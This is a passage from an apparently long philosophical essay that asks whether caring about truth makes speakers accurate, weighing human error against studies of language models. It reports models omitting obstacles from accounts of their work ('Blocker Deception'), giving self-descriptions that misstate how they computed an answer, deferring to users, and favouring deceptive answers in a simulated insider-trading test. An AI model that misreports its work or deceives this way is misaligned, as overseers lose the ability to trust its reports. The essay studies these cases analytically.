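Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.25, surprisal rises by about 0.69. After a swap, average surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. Cetoli concludes that every model registered the interference internally, though hardly any could report what had happened.

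This resembles the Tübingen experiment, in which people's pupils widened after swaps they didn't report, but it is weaker evidence of covert detection. An absurd word makes the rest of a sentence harder for any language model to predict, even one that can't recognize tampering. Most of the replies also became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, unlike the answers of people who praised the wrong photograph.

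Other researchers have planted a concept directly in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some models sometimes did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) added trials that changed only the prompt. Two of the three models tested reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported a planted concept in the prompt-only trials. These models may have detected that something was odd without being able to identify it. Marchant and her colleagues suggested much the same about people in choice blindness experiments.

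### Sticking to one's own answer

People tend to become more favourable to an option once they have chosen it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in language models. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, showed it advice supposedly from another model whose accuracy they stated, and then asked for a final answer. In half of the trials, they hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx". Researchers can't run this test on people because they can't erase a person's memory of an answer in this way.

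The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The table shows how often its final answer differed from its first, including when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model.

| Source of the first answer, as described to the model | First answer hidden | First answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Another model of similar size | 31.3% | 33.2% |

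Seeing its own answer made the model much less likely to change it, while seeing another model's answer made no significant difference. A similar model's answer should be about equally good evidence, so the model seems to have given its own answer extra weight because it was its own. When the researchers used an easy question and replaced the correct first answer with a wrong one, the model usually changed it, so it wasn't merely copying. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

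Psychologists often explain this bias in people by a wish to avoid regret or to appear consistent. A model presumably has neither wish, so the pattern can arise without them. These wishes could still cause the bias in people, since the model learned from text by people who defend their decisions and may have picked up the pattern from that text.

Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

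(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average, while agreement raised it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. In this example, disagreement would take its confidence down to about 61%. Gemma even deferred to an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is chance on a two-way question. It switched more often than not if it had been less than about 77% confident in its hidden answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may encourage this deference, which would also help explain why Wu's models gave way so readily.

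### Political reasoning with and without a party

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American studies of political reasoning with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In one of the original studies, people who expected to justify their party allegiance moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. In another, people took their party's position on oil drilling and immigration when they read that the parties were far apart. The models received the same information and questions but were not told to act as a Democrat or a Republican.

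Pate and colleagues compared how support for each policy varied across a study's conditions in people and in models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. No model matched people closely. GPT-4o mini's results had a moderate correlation with people's in the energy study (0.53), but a negative one in the study of divided parties (−0.26). Asking some of the models to give their reasons, or to answer as people with particular demographic traits, didn't produce the human pattern either.

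Many of the models often declined to give an opinion. Only three answered enough questions for the researchers to include them in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't answer enough to be included in any. The "no human-like pattern" result is therefore based on fewer comparisons than the number of models suggests. The original studies date from 2013 to 2016, so some models may also have been trained on text about the policies, or even about the studies.

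A model with no party can't be loyal to one, so critics of AI would predict roughly this result. Having no stake in the answer looks like an advantage on this test, but it didn't make the models better at following arguments. When people rated the arguments for a policy as stronger than those against it, they generally supported the policy more, with correlations across conditions of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured this. The models' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. The policy questions had no correct answers, so none of these results measure reliability.

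Models behave differently when given an identity. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) instructed models to respond as certain kinds of people and reported human-like motivated reasoning. As *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) summarizes the finding, models given a political identity judged evidence by how well it fitted that identity. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a neutral social media user generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but models playing left-wing or right-wing users divided along political lines.

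An actor playing a partisan can convincingly dismiss an inconvenient study without holding any view on it. A language model can do the same because it has learned from a great deal of partisan writing, and a persona indicates which kind to continue. Biased answers, whether from models or people, are therefore poor evidence that the speaker cares about the side they favor.

Who the user is can also affect a model's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with users who had expressed a position on abortion and then asked about gun control. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), Grok's answers to strongly anti-abortion users averaged 3.08, while its averages for all other groups were between 4.5 and 5.3. GPT's averages for the groups with the most opposed views on abortion differed by less than 0.2, Gemma refused to answer,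 and the other assistants' answers showed no relationship to the user's position on abortion. Models can tell an audience what it probably wants to hear, but most of them didn't on this question.

### Explanations that misdescribe the process

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a clear example of a model confabulating about itself. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these led to 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

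Carrying the 1 is the method schools teach, and anyone who saw only the sum and the answer would probably guess that Claude had used it. Nisbett and Wilson's participants likewise gave the reasons that outsiders would have guessed. Claude learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of it, but its training gave it a different way of adding. The tracing method reveals only part of what happens inside a model, and this is only one sum. But most people who carry a 1 can report it, so here the model seems worse than people at describing its own steps.

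A model sometimes reports a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the experimenter makes the model always write its most probable token until it has given that reply. Every run is then in the same state. If the experimenter now allows some randomness and asks for the number, the model may answer 3 in one run and 7 in another. Neither number can have been the secret choice, because the two runs were identical until the question was asked. Participants in the choice blindness experiments, by contrast, had made a choice that they could forget or misreport.

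All of these experiments used models that were small or that newer models had surpassed by late 2026. The newest evidence concerns a more practical kind of self-report, a model's account of its own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

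If an instruction is enough to make a model mention the missing file, the model could probably have mentioned it before. That would make it more like the silent participants in Tübingen than like a patient who can't check a memory. This isn't certain, because the instruction may also have led the model to look again at what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception", but an omission doesn't establish a motive. Shkolnikov argues that a false report is evidence of deceit only if the model favours it because of what it gains by misleading someone. For a missing file, that would mean testing whether the model leaves out obstacles more often when this makes its work look better.

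### Whether the models had anything at stake

None of these experiments measured whether anything mattered to the models. Wu, Kumaran and Pate compared how models responded to different messages, and the idea that the models had nothing to lose comes from the critics' theory. Some of Pate's models read, as the human participants had, that they would have to justify their opinions later, which is a social risk for a person but may be only another sentence in the prompt for a model.

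Training is the most likely source of anything like a stake, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that training gives a model goals of its own. The experiments don't test that denial, because they used models that were already trained and didn't vary the rewards used in training. A model that gives in to a user may be following a pattern that raters rewarded, whether or not approval is good for the model in any sense.

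Shkolnikov's test for deceit is a step towards a measurement. In a simulated stock market, a model can trade on inside information and later report whether it did. Denying a real trade protects its gains, while admitting to one that never happened gains it nothing. A model that leans towards falsehood only in the first case is responding to what the falsehood would earn. In some of Shkolnikov's experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly a model favoured a deceptive answer. However, the prompt gave the model its goal of making money, as a board game gives players a reason to guard toy banknotes. Using the same approach to test for a stake in being right would require giving the model itself something to lose by being wrong, and it isn't clear what it could lose.

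## The objection to caring as the cause of accuracy

No experiment has compared a speaker who cares about truth with one who doesn't but is otherwise the same. The parity objection has to work from human error instead. Against the causal reading, on which caring about truth makes speakers accurate, it runs as follows:

1. People care about truth and often have a great deal to lose by being wrong.
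2. People are still unreliable on many kinds of question, including questions about their own past and their own reasons.
3. So caring about truth is not enough to make a speaker reliable.
4. If caring is not enough to make a speaker reliable, a speaker can be reliable without caring.
5. So a language model could be reliable even if nothing matters to it.

The evidence for the first two premises is good. The patient who thought she had a baby to feed cared whether the baby had eaten, and students in Nairobi tried harder when offered a month's income but didn't solve more of the hardest problems. Step 3 follows from these premises. Step 4 is a mistake, because something can be necessary without being enough. A car needs fuel to start, for example, even though a full tank won't start it if the battery is flat.

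The conclusion may still be true, but human error doesn't establish it. Whether human error can refute the causal reading depends on what its defender claims.

| Claim | What would refute it | Does human error refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Caring is enough for reliability | Speakers who care and are unreliable | Yes |
| Caring is necessary for reliability | A reliable speaker that doesn't care | No |
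| Caring usually helps | Caring speakers who generally do no better than similar speakers who don't care | No |

Let c be the share of true answers from speakers who care about truth, and n the share from otherwise similar speakers who don't. If caring is enough, c should be close to 100%. If caring is necessary, n should be low, and if caring usually helps, c should be higher than n. Studies of human error measure only c. If c is 60%, n could be 40% or 80%, so we can't tell from these studies whether caring helps.

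Experiments that vary what people have at stake come closer to comparing people who care with people who don't. They suggest that caring more helps when people have a skill they aren't fully using, or when they get feedback and time to learn from it, but none of the experiments included anyone who cared about nothing.

Critics who expect models to be unreliable because they don't care are assuming that caring is necessary for accuracy, or at least a great help. They might argue that every reliable witness or scientist we know of cares about something, but so does nearly every unreliable one, and the differences between people seem to come largely from training, feedback and whether their memory works. Still, because almost everyone cares to some degree, a study of people could easily miss what caring contributes, even if accuracy depends on it.

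Calculators and railway timetables are reliable, though they don't care about anything. A critic can answer that they are reliable because people cared enough to design and check them. That is reasonable, but the claim then requires only that someone cared, not necessarily the speaker. Language models also meet that condition, because they learn from text by people who mostly wanted to get things right, and their developers test the results.

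### Inferring indifference from errors

Human error counts more strongly against the reverse argument, that a model can't care about truth because it says so many false things. This argument assumes that caring about truth is enough to keep a speaker from saying them.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the flattering view of people behind such arguments "anthropofabulation", a term he introduced in 2013 while writing about animal minds. It means scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he gives examples from research on chimpanzees. Some experiments tested children on a caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with a stranger behind a plastic screen. Researchers who assumed that human intelligence doesn't depend on such support could overlook the difference.

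Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks, including language models, need far more examples than people do. People intuitively count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in at least ten images a second, or 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He thinks a fair count would be tens of thousands of examples.

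Buckner's argument corrects the human side of the comparison without rating machines any higher. Buckner (2021) says in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that neural networks may be an unflattering mirror in which people can see their own faults. He says he isn't trying to prove that the networks think as people do, and he leaves out language.

Cappelen and Dever take the argument much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They hold that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs and goals, and they devote a chapter to the errors that critics cite against this view. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it named a man who had supposedly walked across at low tide in 1975 in about five hours. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered no.

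Cappelen and Dever reply that all of this, and more, is true of humans. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that they lack beliefs. A critic might answer that models make too many errors, and Cappelen and Dever mention an early model that solved 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, compared with 78% for people. They respond that success rates depend on which tasks the tester picks, and that newer models do better. Every model Cappelen and Dever discuss has since been replaced, so those figures are no longer a good basis for the criticism.

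A critic might also say that the Channel answer is too wild to be an ordinary mistake. If asked for the capital of Missouri, someone who says "St. Louis" has probably understood the question, but someone who says "grilled cheese sandwiches" probably hasn't. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a strange answer counts less against the speaker once we can explain it. The question implied that people had walked across the Channel, and a system with a strong tendency to do as asked would name a record-holder. HW's claim that he had been married for four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32, was just as wild, but he made it after severe brain damage.

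They also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Millions of people wrote the text it learned from, mostly intending to say true things. Training then kept the settings that scored well and changed those that scored badly, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood by favouring animals whose hearts pumped it well. But in the first stage of training, a network scores well by predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. On a page claiming that the moon landings were faked, a network scores better by predicting the false sentence. Later training that rewards checkable answers fits their account more closely.

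Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who notes that models mix truths with plausible falsehoods and concludes that plausibility rather than truth governs their outputs. They answer that people also produce plenty of bullshit and still count as aiming at truth. This answers the inference from errors well, but it gives no positive reason to think that models aim at truth. Settling the dispute requires a measure of indifference to truth that isn't just a count of mistakes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes one, the Bullshit Index, based on Frankfurt's definition of bullshit.

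Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the parity argument in *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles on human and artificial cognition. The review compares models' invented citations with false memories. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question said they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. The review treats such errors as a problem for any memory that works by association. It also cites choice blindness as evidence that people's preferences are less stable than they think.

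But similar mistakes can have different causes, and a review that looks for parallels will find many. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge an important difference that a comparison of error rates alone would miss. People's errors vary from person to person and tend to come with tiredness, stress or a difficult task, while models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, and every copy of a model repeats its errors.

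### Experiments designed to trap people

A defender of the causal reading can object that psychologists designed many of these experiments to produce mistakes. Few shoppers ever come across a jam jar with a lid at both ends, for example. Suppose a woman correctly answers 99% of ordinary questions but only 20% of trick questions. If one question in a hundred is a trick, she is right 98.2% of the time, but she would score only 20% in an experiment made up entirely of trick questions.

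This is a fair objection to using the experiments to estimate how often people are wrong on a normal day. It doesn't show that caring is enough, because the woman may care just as much about the trick questions. Some of the mistakes also didn't involve tricks. The cancer patients who misunderstood what chemotherapy could do were answering questions about their own treatment.

The same objection can be made in defense of language models, since researchers set traps for them too. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that isolated failures are weak evidence that a speaker lacks an ability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two without noticing that the ark was Noah's, and early models made the same mistake.

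In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models sometimes gave that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases the question resembles a familiar one so closely that the familiar answer comes too quickly.

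Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about vision. The inside of a mask looks like a face bulging outwards because almost every face people see bulges outwards. Nobody takes this illusion to show that people can't see. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training determines which conditions are normal for a model, as evolution did for human eyes, so a question that seems easy to us may be abnormal for a model.

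This defense could excuse almost any failure. It also does little to reassure the person asking. People roughly know when their eyes are likely to mislead them, such as in fog, but a user may not know that an ordinary-looking question is unusual for the model.

### Caring about the wrong thing

Another reply is that the human evidence is about the wrong kind of caring. The farmers in the wheat experiment wanted a high price, and the debaters wanted their side to win. Both groups had a stake in the answer, whereas the causal reading is about wanting to be right. The experiment on news headlines supports this reply, because paying people to be accurate improved their judgments, while paying them to identify what their allies would like made those judgments worse.

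The reply works for much of the evidence on motivated reasoning but not for all human error. The Nairobi students stood to gain nothing from their answers except payment for correct ones. The large bonus made them work longer, so by a reasonable measure they cared more about being right, but on most of the problems they did no better. A defender could say that they still didn't care enough, but if the only proof of caring enough is a correct answer, the claim that caring produces correct answers is empty.

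Accepting the reply also narrows the causal reading considerably. In a passage on motivation, Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a model "does not care about truth, utility, moral implications, outcomes, or death". If only caring about truth makes speakers accurate, a model's indifference to the other items on that list doesn't support the claim that it is unreliable. Fear of death can make a patient read everything about her illness, or stop her from opening the letter with her results. A critic who infers that a model is unreliable because it lacks a body or a reputation must therefore show that having these makes people care about truth in particular.

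Training can bias a model's answers even if the model wants nothing and so has no favourite answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters prefer polished, comprehensive answers and penalize admissions of uncertainty, so training on their ratings rewards models for sounding confident. Its example is a model that estimates when a package will arrive without access to any shipping records. The model's answers can lean towards whatever raters approved of, as a flatterer's do, whether or not the model cares about approval.

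### Correction from outside

Defenders of the causal reading can also cite Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point that "the world, other agents, and institutions continually push back" against human error. A cook who misreads a recipe tastes the result, and a scientist who miscalculates may hear about it from a reviewer. On this reply, the number of mistakes matters less than what happens after people make them.

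The evidence on groups and forecasters supports the objection. Students who had to defend their choice of cards to each other solved the card task far more often than students working alone, and forecasters improved over months in which they learned how events turned out. Outside correction also predictably fails where people don't learn the results of their choices. A voter rarely finds out what a tariff did, and a doctor may never hear that a patient she sent home went to another hospital.

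But this makes caring at most part of the explanation, and models receive correction too, including when they search documents or run code. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think adding these abilities makes a system more convincing without increasing its knowledge. Yet they count institutions and other people in favour of human judgment, even though those are also outside a person's head. A doctor's blood tests, for example, still count as support for a diagnosis when a laboratory does them.

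Their better argument is that a model has nowhere to test a claim or withdraw it. Caring could matter here, because a person who doesn't mind being wrong may ignore an objection. The experiments suggest a different problem, at least in the models they tested. Most of Wu's models firmly rejected a false account of what they had chosen, but usually gave in when a user simply said the other answer was better. HW had nearly the opposite problem, inventing a new story for each objection. A speaker has to tell good objections from bad ones to benefit from correction, and wanting to be right doesn't guarantee that ability.

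### Human mistakes as an excuse

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thinks the comparison with people is irrelevant. His *Humans versus Machines* lists reasons why people say false things, including lying, forgetting, drugs and mental illness. He says models instead make errors because they produce every statement, true or false, by working out which words are likely. The goal of AI research isn't to copy people, so pointing to human mistakes doesn't fix the models' errors.

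This is right as advice to engineers. An airline couldn't defend a faulty autopilot by pointing out that pilots also make mistakes. But the parity objection, properly stated, is about what we can infer from mistakes about their cause, not whether they are excusable. A model can be unfit for a job whether or not it cares about truth.

Marcus's point about a single process is less convincing, because human memory also produces true and false memories by much the same means. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", people often confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Grzankowski and colleagues describe this effect, which psychologists usually explain by the same spread of associations that helps people remember words that were on the list. Marcus's claim that models never check their facts holds for a model working only from its training, but a system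 that looks up a source can check at least some of what it says.

The charge of anthropofabulation doesn't fit Marcus well, because his book *Kluge* compares human memory unfavourably with a computer's, which stores each item at a known address. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* criticizes him for judging people against an ideal that ignores the resources needed to store and search so much information.

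Marcus doesn't give the causal reading much support either. He expects AI to improve when researchers build systems in which "facts are first-class citizens", and he doesn't say that such systems would have to care about anything. He mentions that models have no egos or financial interests only to explain why they don't lie. If he is right, better design alone could make a machine reliable, whether or not it cares about truth.

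### Two explanations of a diagnosis

Suppose a man gets off a long flight with a swollen, painful calf. A doctor and a language model both tell him that he may well have a blood clot in a deep vein. Both point out that sitting still for hours raises the risk of a clot and that only one leg is swollen.

Neither explanation necessarily describes how the speaker reached the diagnosis. The doctor may have thought of a clot because she missed one last month. The model may have reached its answer by steps it can't report, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Buckner distinguishes what caused a decision from what justifies it. He describes a system that learned from people's comments on the video game Frogger to attach reasons to a neural network's moves. People found these reasons more satisfying than more accurate accounts of what had caused the moves.

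The patient can use a justification to check the diagnosis even if it didn't cause the diagnosis. He can see that only one leg is swollen, look up whether long flights raise the risk, and have an ultrasound scan. The cause matters more if he suspects that something irrelevant produced the diagnosis, such as the clinic's income from scans or a remark of his that the model repeated.

The patient most needs to know how often each speaker is right about patients like him. If 200 of 1,000 such patients have a clot, a speaker might correctly identify 180 of them and wrongly diagnose a clot in 80 of the other 800. Of that speaker's 260 clot diagnoses, 180, or about 69%, are correct. The figure is the same for a doctor or a model with that record. If the doctor's concern for her patients makes her more accurate, her record already includes the benefit, so the patient shouldn't raise his estimate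 further because of it.

Patients seldom have such records, and without them a doctor's concern is useful evidence. If a patient knows that his doctor could lose her licence, or that she stayed late to read his notes, he has some reason to think she has been careful. He has no similar reason to trust a model, so he depends more on published tests of it on patients like him. A confident tone, from the doctor or the model, is a poor substitute for such evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible, and a study in which people learned only with experience to discount misplaced confidence.

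He might ask for a second opinion. If three doctors each miss 10% of clots, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same clot only once in 1,000 cases. Three copies of a model that miss the same 10% will all miss 100 in 1,000. The difference is smaller in practice, because doctors who trained together share some blind spots and a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But Tremblay's point about repeated errors still means that agreement between models may be worth less than agreement between doctors with equally good records.

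In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi imagines learning that your doctor has never touched a body and has only read millions of patient reports. Most people would find this alarming. The imaginary doctor lacks experience, though. She might care deeply about her patients and still not know how a leg with a blood clot feels to the touch, while an experienced doctor who had stopped caring might recognize it at once.

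Caring could matter most when a case is unlike those in anyone's records. Suppose the man's foot is also cold, which isn't typical of cases like his. A doctor who dreads missing something may stop and examine him again even when no rule requires it. A model with an equally good record on ordinary cases might stop too, or it might give the usual answer. The patient couldn't tell which from its record, but researchers could find out by testing the model on unusual cases, without first settling whether it cares.

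## The objection to caring as part of what truthfulness is

The man with the swollen calf could use tests on unusual cases to judge how far to rely on a model, but on the constitutive reading those tests wouldn't show whether the model is truthful, because only a being that cares about truth can be. This reading implies nothing about how often any speaker will be right, so a list of human errors doesn't obviously contradict it, and the parity objection has to rest on some other weakness.

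### Being able to make a mistake

In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland used the word "derivative" for meaning that a thing gets from something else that already has it. He believed that human thought has original meaning, and that this requires an ability to take responsibility. If a map of Athens shows a street in the wrong place, the map is false, but the mistake belongs to whoever drew it. If Haugeland was right, a model's sentences can likewise be false, because of how people use the words, without the model having made a mistake.

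Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes an example Haugeland used to argue for this. Some birds evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are safe, and they avoid anything yellow. A healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the bird responds to yellow and the butterfly was yellow.

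*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on Haugeland, explains what he thought the bird lacks. Suppose a walker sees a deer across a field, goes closer and sees a cow. The essay points out that these two sightings conflict only if she also holds that deer don't turn into cows. She must be committed to that principle, too, because if she dropped it whenever two sightings clashed, she would never have to admit she had been wrong. This commitment is what Haugeland meant by giving a damn.

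On this view, human error is not a counterexample, because only someone who is answerable to truth can fall short of it. Some philosophers of language treat assertion in a similar way. Timothy Williamson, as Garcia Carpintero presents him, defines assertion by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Someone who asserts what they don't know breaks the rule but still makes an assertion. Every confabulation and biased forecast in the experiments could be a failure of this kind.

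Williams thought that accuracy involves resisting one's own wishes, which is another reason to think that truthfulness requires caring. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that virtues in general correct for human weaknesses, as courage does for fear. A woman who reads her whole biopsy report, though she wants to stop at the first reassuring sentence, shows accuracy in Williams's sense. Software that extracts the same information without error has no such wish to resist.

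This makes human weakness part of the explanation of why accuracy is a virtue, so evidence of weakness can hardly refute it. But the patient mainly wants the pathologist's wishes kept out of the report. She has little reason to mind whether the pathologist resisted them or never had any. Models may also have something to resist. Wu's models readily gave in to users, which suggests that training had left them with a tendency to agree. If more training taught a model not to give in, it would have overcome that tendency, though Williams would presumably not call that a virtue.

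### How much error the definition can allow

Human error does cause trouble for Haugeland in one place, his proposal that rationality is the standard for having beliefs. On his account, if a creature's supposed beliefs conflict, we try to explain the conflict away, and if we can't, we stop treating the creature as a believer. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that people's actual beliefs almost always contain inconsistencies. HW, who said he had been married for four months and had grown children, would do very badly by this standard, and most healthy people would fail a strict version of it.

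A defender of the definition can relax the standard until people pass. But then a model might pass too, and we would have to test how consistent it is to find out, even though the definition was meant to settle the question in advance.

The defender could instead say that being answerable for errors matters, however many one makes. Toribio's paper separates two kinds of error that Haugeland treated as one. Toribio argues that the bird did get something wrong, since it behaved as if the butterfly were poisonous and lost a meal, but that it couldn't have been expected to do better. Toribio calls this mindless misrepresentation.

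Toribio contrasts the bird with Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has read that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons, and he can find the mistake in them himself. Toribio calls Joe's mistake a cognitive error and says he is to blame for it.

Criminal law draws a similar line. Toribio describes Ngok Keir, a man in Sudan who heard a noise in a grain field that monkeys often raided. He threw his fishing spear at what he took to be a monkey and killed a woman who was harvesting. The court found him not guilty because he didn't know she was human and spearing monkeys was legal. Toribio also describes a woman with dementia who mistakes her granddaughter for a wild animal and suffocates her, and who isn't responsible either.

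By this test, many of the human errors in the experiments aren't culpable. A patient whose brain no longer separates old memories from current ones is in much the same position as the woman with dementia. A student in Nairobi who had never learned to use base rates could hardly have worked out the answer in a few minutes. The people who rejected their own arguments when they thought a stranger had written them are more like Joe, because they were able to find the flaw but hadn't looked for it.

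The patient's case is a problem for the view that only answerable speakers can be truthful. If he isn't answerable for what he says about his past, then on that subject he seems no more capable of truthfulness than the bird. A defender of the view can reply that illness excuses him without removing him from the community of people who owe each other the truth, much as a player with a broken leg is still on the team. That is reasonable, but it makes his truthfulness depend on his place among other people as well as on his own abilities.

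Joe's case raises a difficulty about current models, which can usually give reasons for an answer and can often find the faulty step if a user asks them to check those reasons. Either this is enough to make some models answerable, or being answerable requires a fuller kind of responsibility that they lack. Toribio doesn't claim to know whether science can explain that kind of responsibility.

### Whether belief aims at truth

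A different argument for the constitutive reading starts from belief. In his essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Williams wrote that beliefs aim at truth, and he used this to explain why people can't believe things at will. A man offered a million pounds to believe the earth is flat has a good reason to want the belief but no evidence for it, so he can't simply decide to believe it. If belief by its nature aims at truth, then truth is the standard for anyone's beliefs, however badly they reason.

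The American philosopher David Velleman developed this idea in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000). A detective can assume that the butler did it, to see what follows, and a novel reader can imagine it. Both treat it as true in a way, but Velleman held that they believe it only if they accept it with the aim of getting the truth right. The aim can be the person's own or belong to a cognitive system that regulates what the person accepts. On this view, wishful thinking interferes with a process that still aims at truth, as wind may blow an arrow off target.

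Nishi Shah raised a problem for this in "How Truth Governs Belief" (2003). When people ask themselves whether to believe that it is raining, they immediately turn to whether it is raining, without weighing how nice it would be if it weren't. An aim strong enough to exclude every other consideration would make wishful thinking impossible, but an aim weak enough to permit it wouldn't explain why people ignore those considerations when they ask themselves what to believe.

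Shah's solution was to treat truth as a standard for belief, so that to think of a state as a belief is to accept that it is correct only if it is true. People apply this standard when they deliberate, but wishes can still influence beliefs they form without deliberating. This fits the evidence on motivated reasoning fairly well. Engelmann's participants didn't ask themselves whether to believe the answer that would spare them a shock, but their fear still seems to have affected how they judged the pattern.

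Ralph Wedgwood, in "The Aim of Belief" (2002), also made correctness part of what belief is, and tried to derive the rules of rational belief from it. On his account, wishful thinking isn't puzzling, because a belief that someone holds for comfort breaks these rules but is still a belief, and it is incorrect if it is false.

Critics doubt that belief has either an aim or a built-in rule. David Owens (2003) compared believing with guessing. A quiz contestant wants to guess correctly, but she can weigh that against other aims, such as not losing points. Nobody can weigh truth against comfort in this way when deciding what to believe, so Owens concluded that belief has no aim in the ordinary sense. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss (2009) argued that the supposed rule can't guide anyone. To follow a rule to believe that it is raining only if it is, a person must first work out whether it is raining,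 and by then she already has a belief about it. On views like these, wishful thinking needn't violate anything in the nature of belief. It is one way people come to believe falsehoods, and they usually have practical reasons to avoid doing so.

Velleman's version also depends on what our cognitive systems are for. If von Hippel and Trivers are right that people evolved to believe some falsehoods because this makes them more persuasive, part of the system that produces human beliefs may have an aim other than truth.

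Even if belief does aim at truth, it doesn't follow that believers must care about truth. Velleman allowed a cognitive system to supply the aim. Schnider's filter seems to be part of such a system, and it works without people being aware of it, so training might supply a model's aim in a similar way. The standard that Shah and Wedgwood describe applies to beliefs whether or not the believer minds breaking it, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who don't care about it. To exclude models, a critic has to return to Haugeland's claim that a being that cares about nothing has no beliefs, a claim that the debate about the aim of belief does little to support.

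### Reasons a self-deceiver can accept

A defender of the constitutive reading can argue that people who deceive themselves still care about truth. Kunda found that people can't believe whatever they like, and need a justification that seems objective. A smoker who wants to think that cigarettes won't harm him remembers a grandfather who smoked until he was 95. If he were indifferent to truth, he wouldn't need this evidence. By contrast, Frankfurt's bluffing student needs only to impress her teacher, whether or not she convinces herself.

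The smoker may have another motive, though. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning evolved for convincing other people. If they are right, he may want a belief that he can defend to others. Similarly, an official who takes bribes may keep immaculate records because he is worried about an audit, not because he cares about public money.

One way to tell these motives apart would be to discredit the reason a person gives. Suppose the smoker's mother tells him that his grandfather gave up cigarettes at 40. If he wants the truth, he should become less confident. If he wanted an excuse, he will find another example, such as an aunt. HW did much the same, though he had a brain injury. Healthy people seem less free to do this, since clear evidence leaves them little room for wishful thinking, as in the experiment with coloured dots.

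The people who refuse a test for Huntington's disease may be better examples than the smoker. Avoiding the result makes sense mainly if they expect to believe it. Someone whose beliefs didn't respond to evidence could take the test, read that she had the gene and carry on hoping.

But this shows that the self-deceiver's beliefs respond to evidence, which is different from wanting them to. A man who hides from his creditors knows that the debt is real, but it doesn't follow that he wants to pay it. Self-deception is therefore decent evidence that human belief is sensitive to truth even when the believer would prefer otherwise, but much weaker evidence that self-deceivers care about truth. A machine could also be sensitive to evidence.

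### Applying the definition to people

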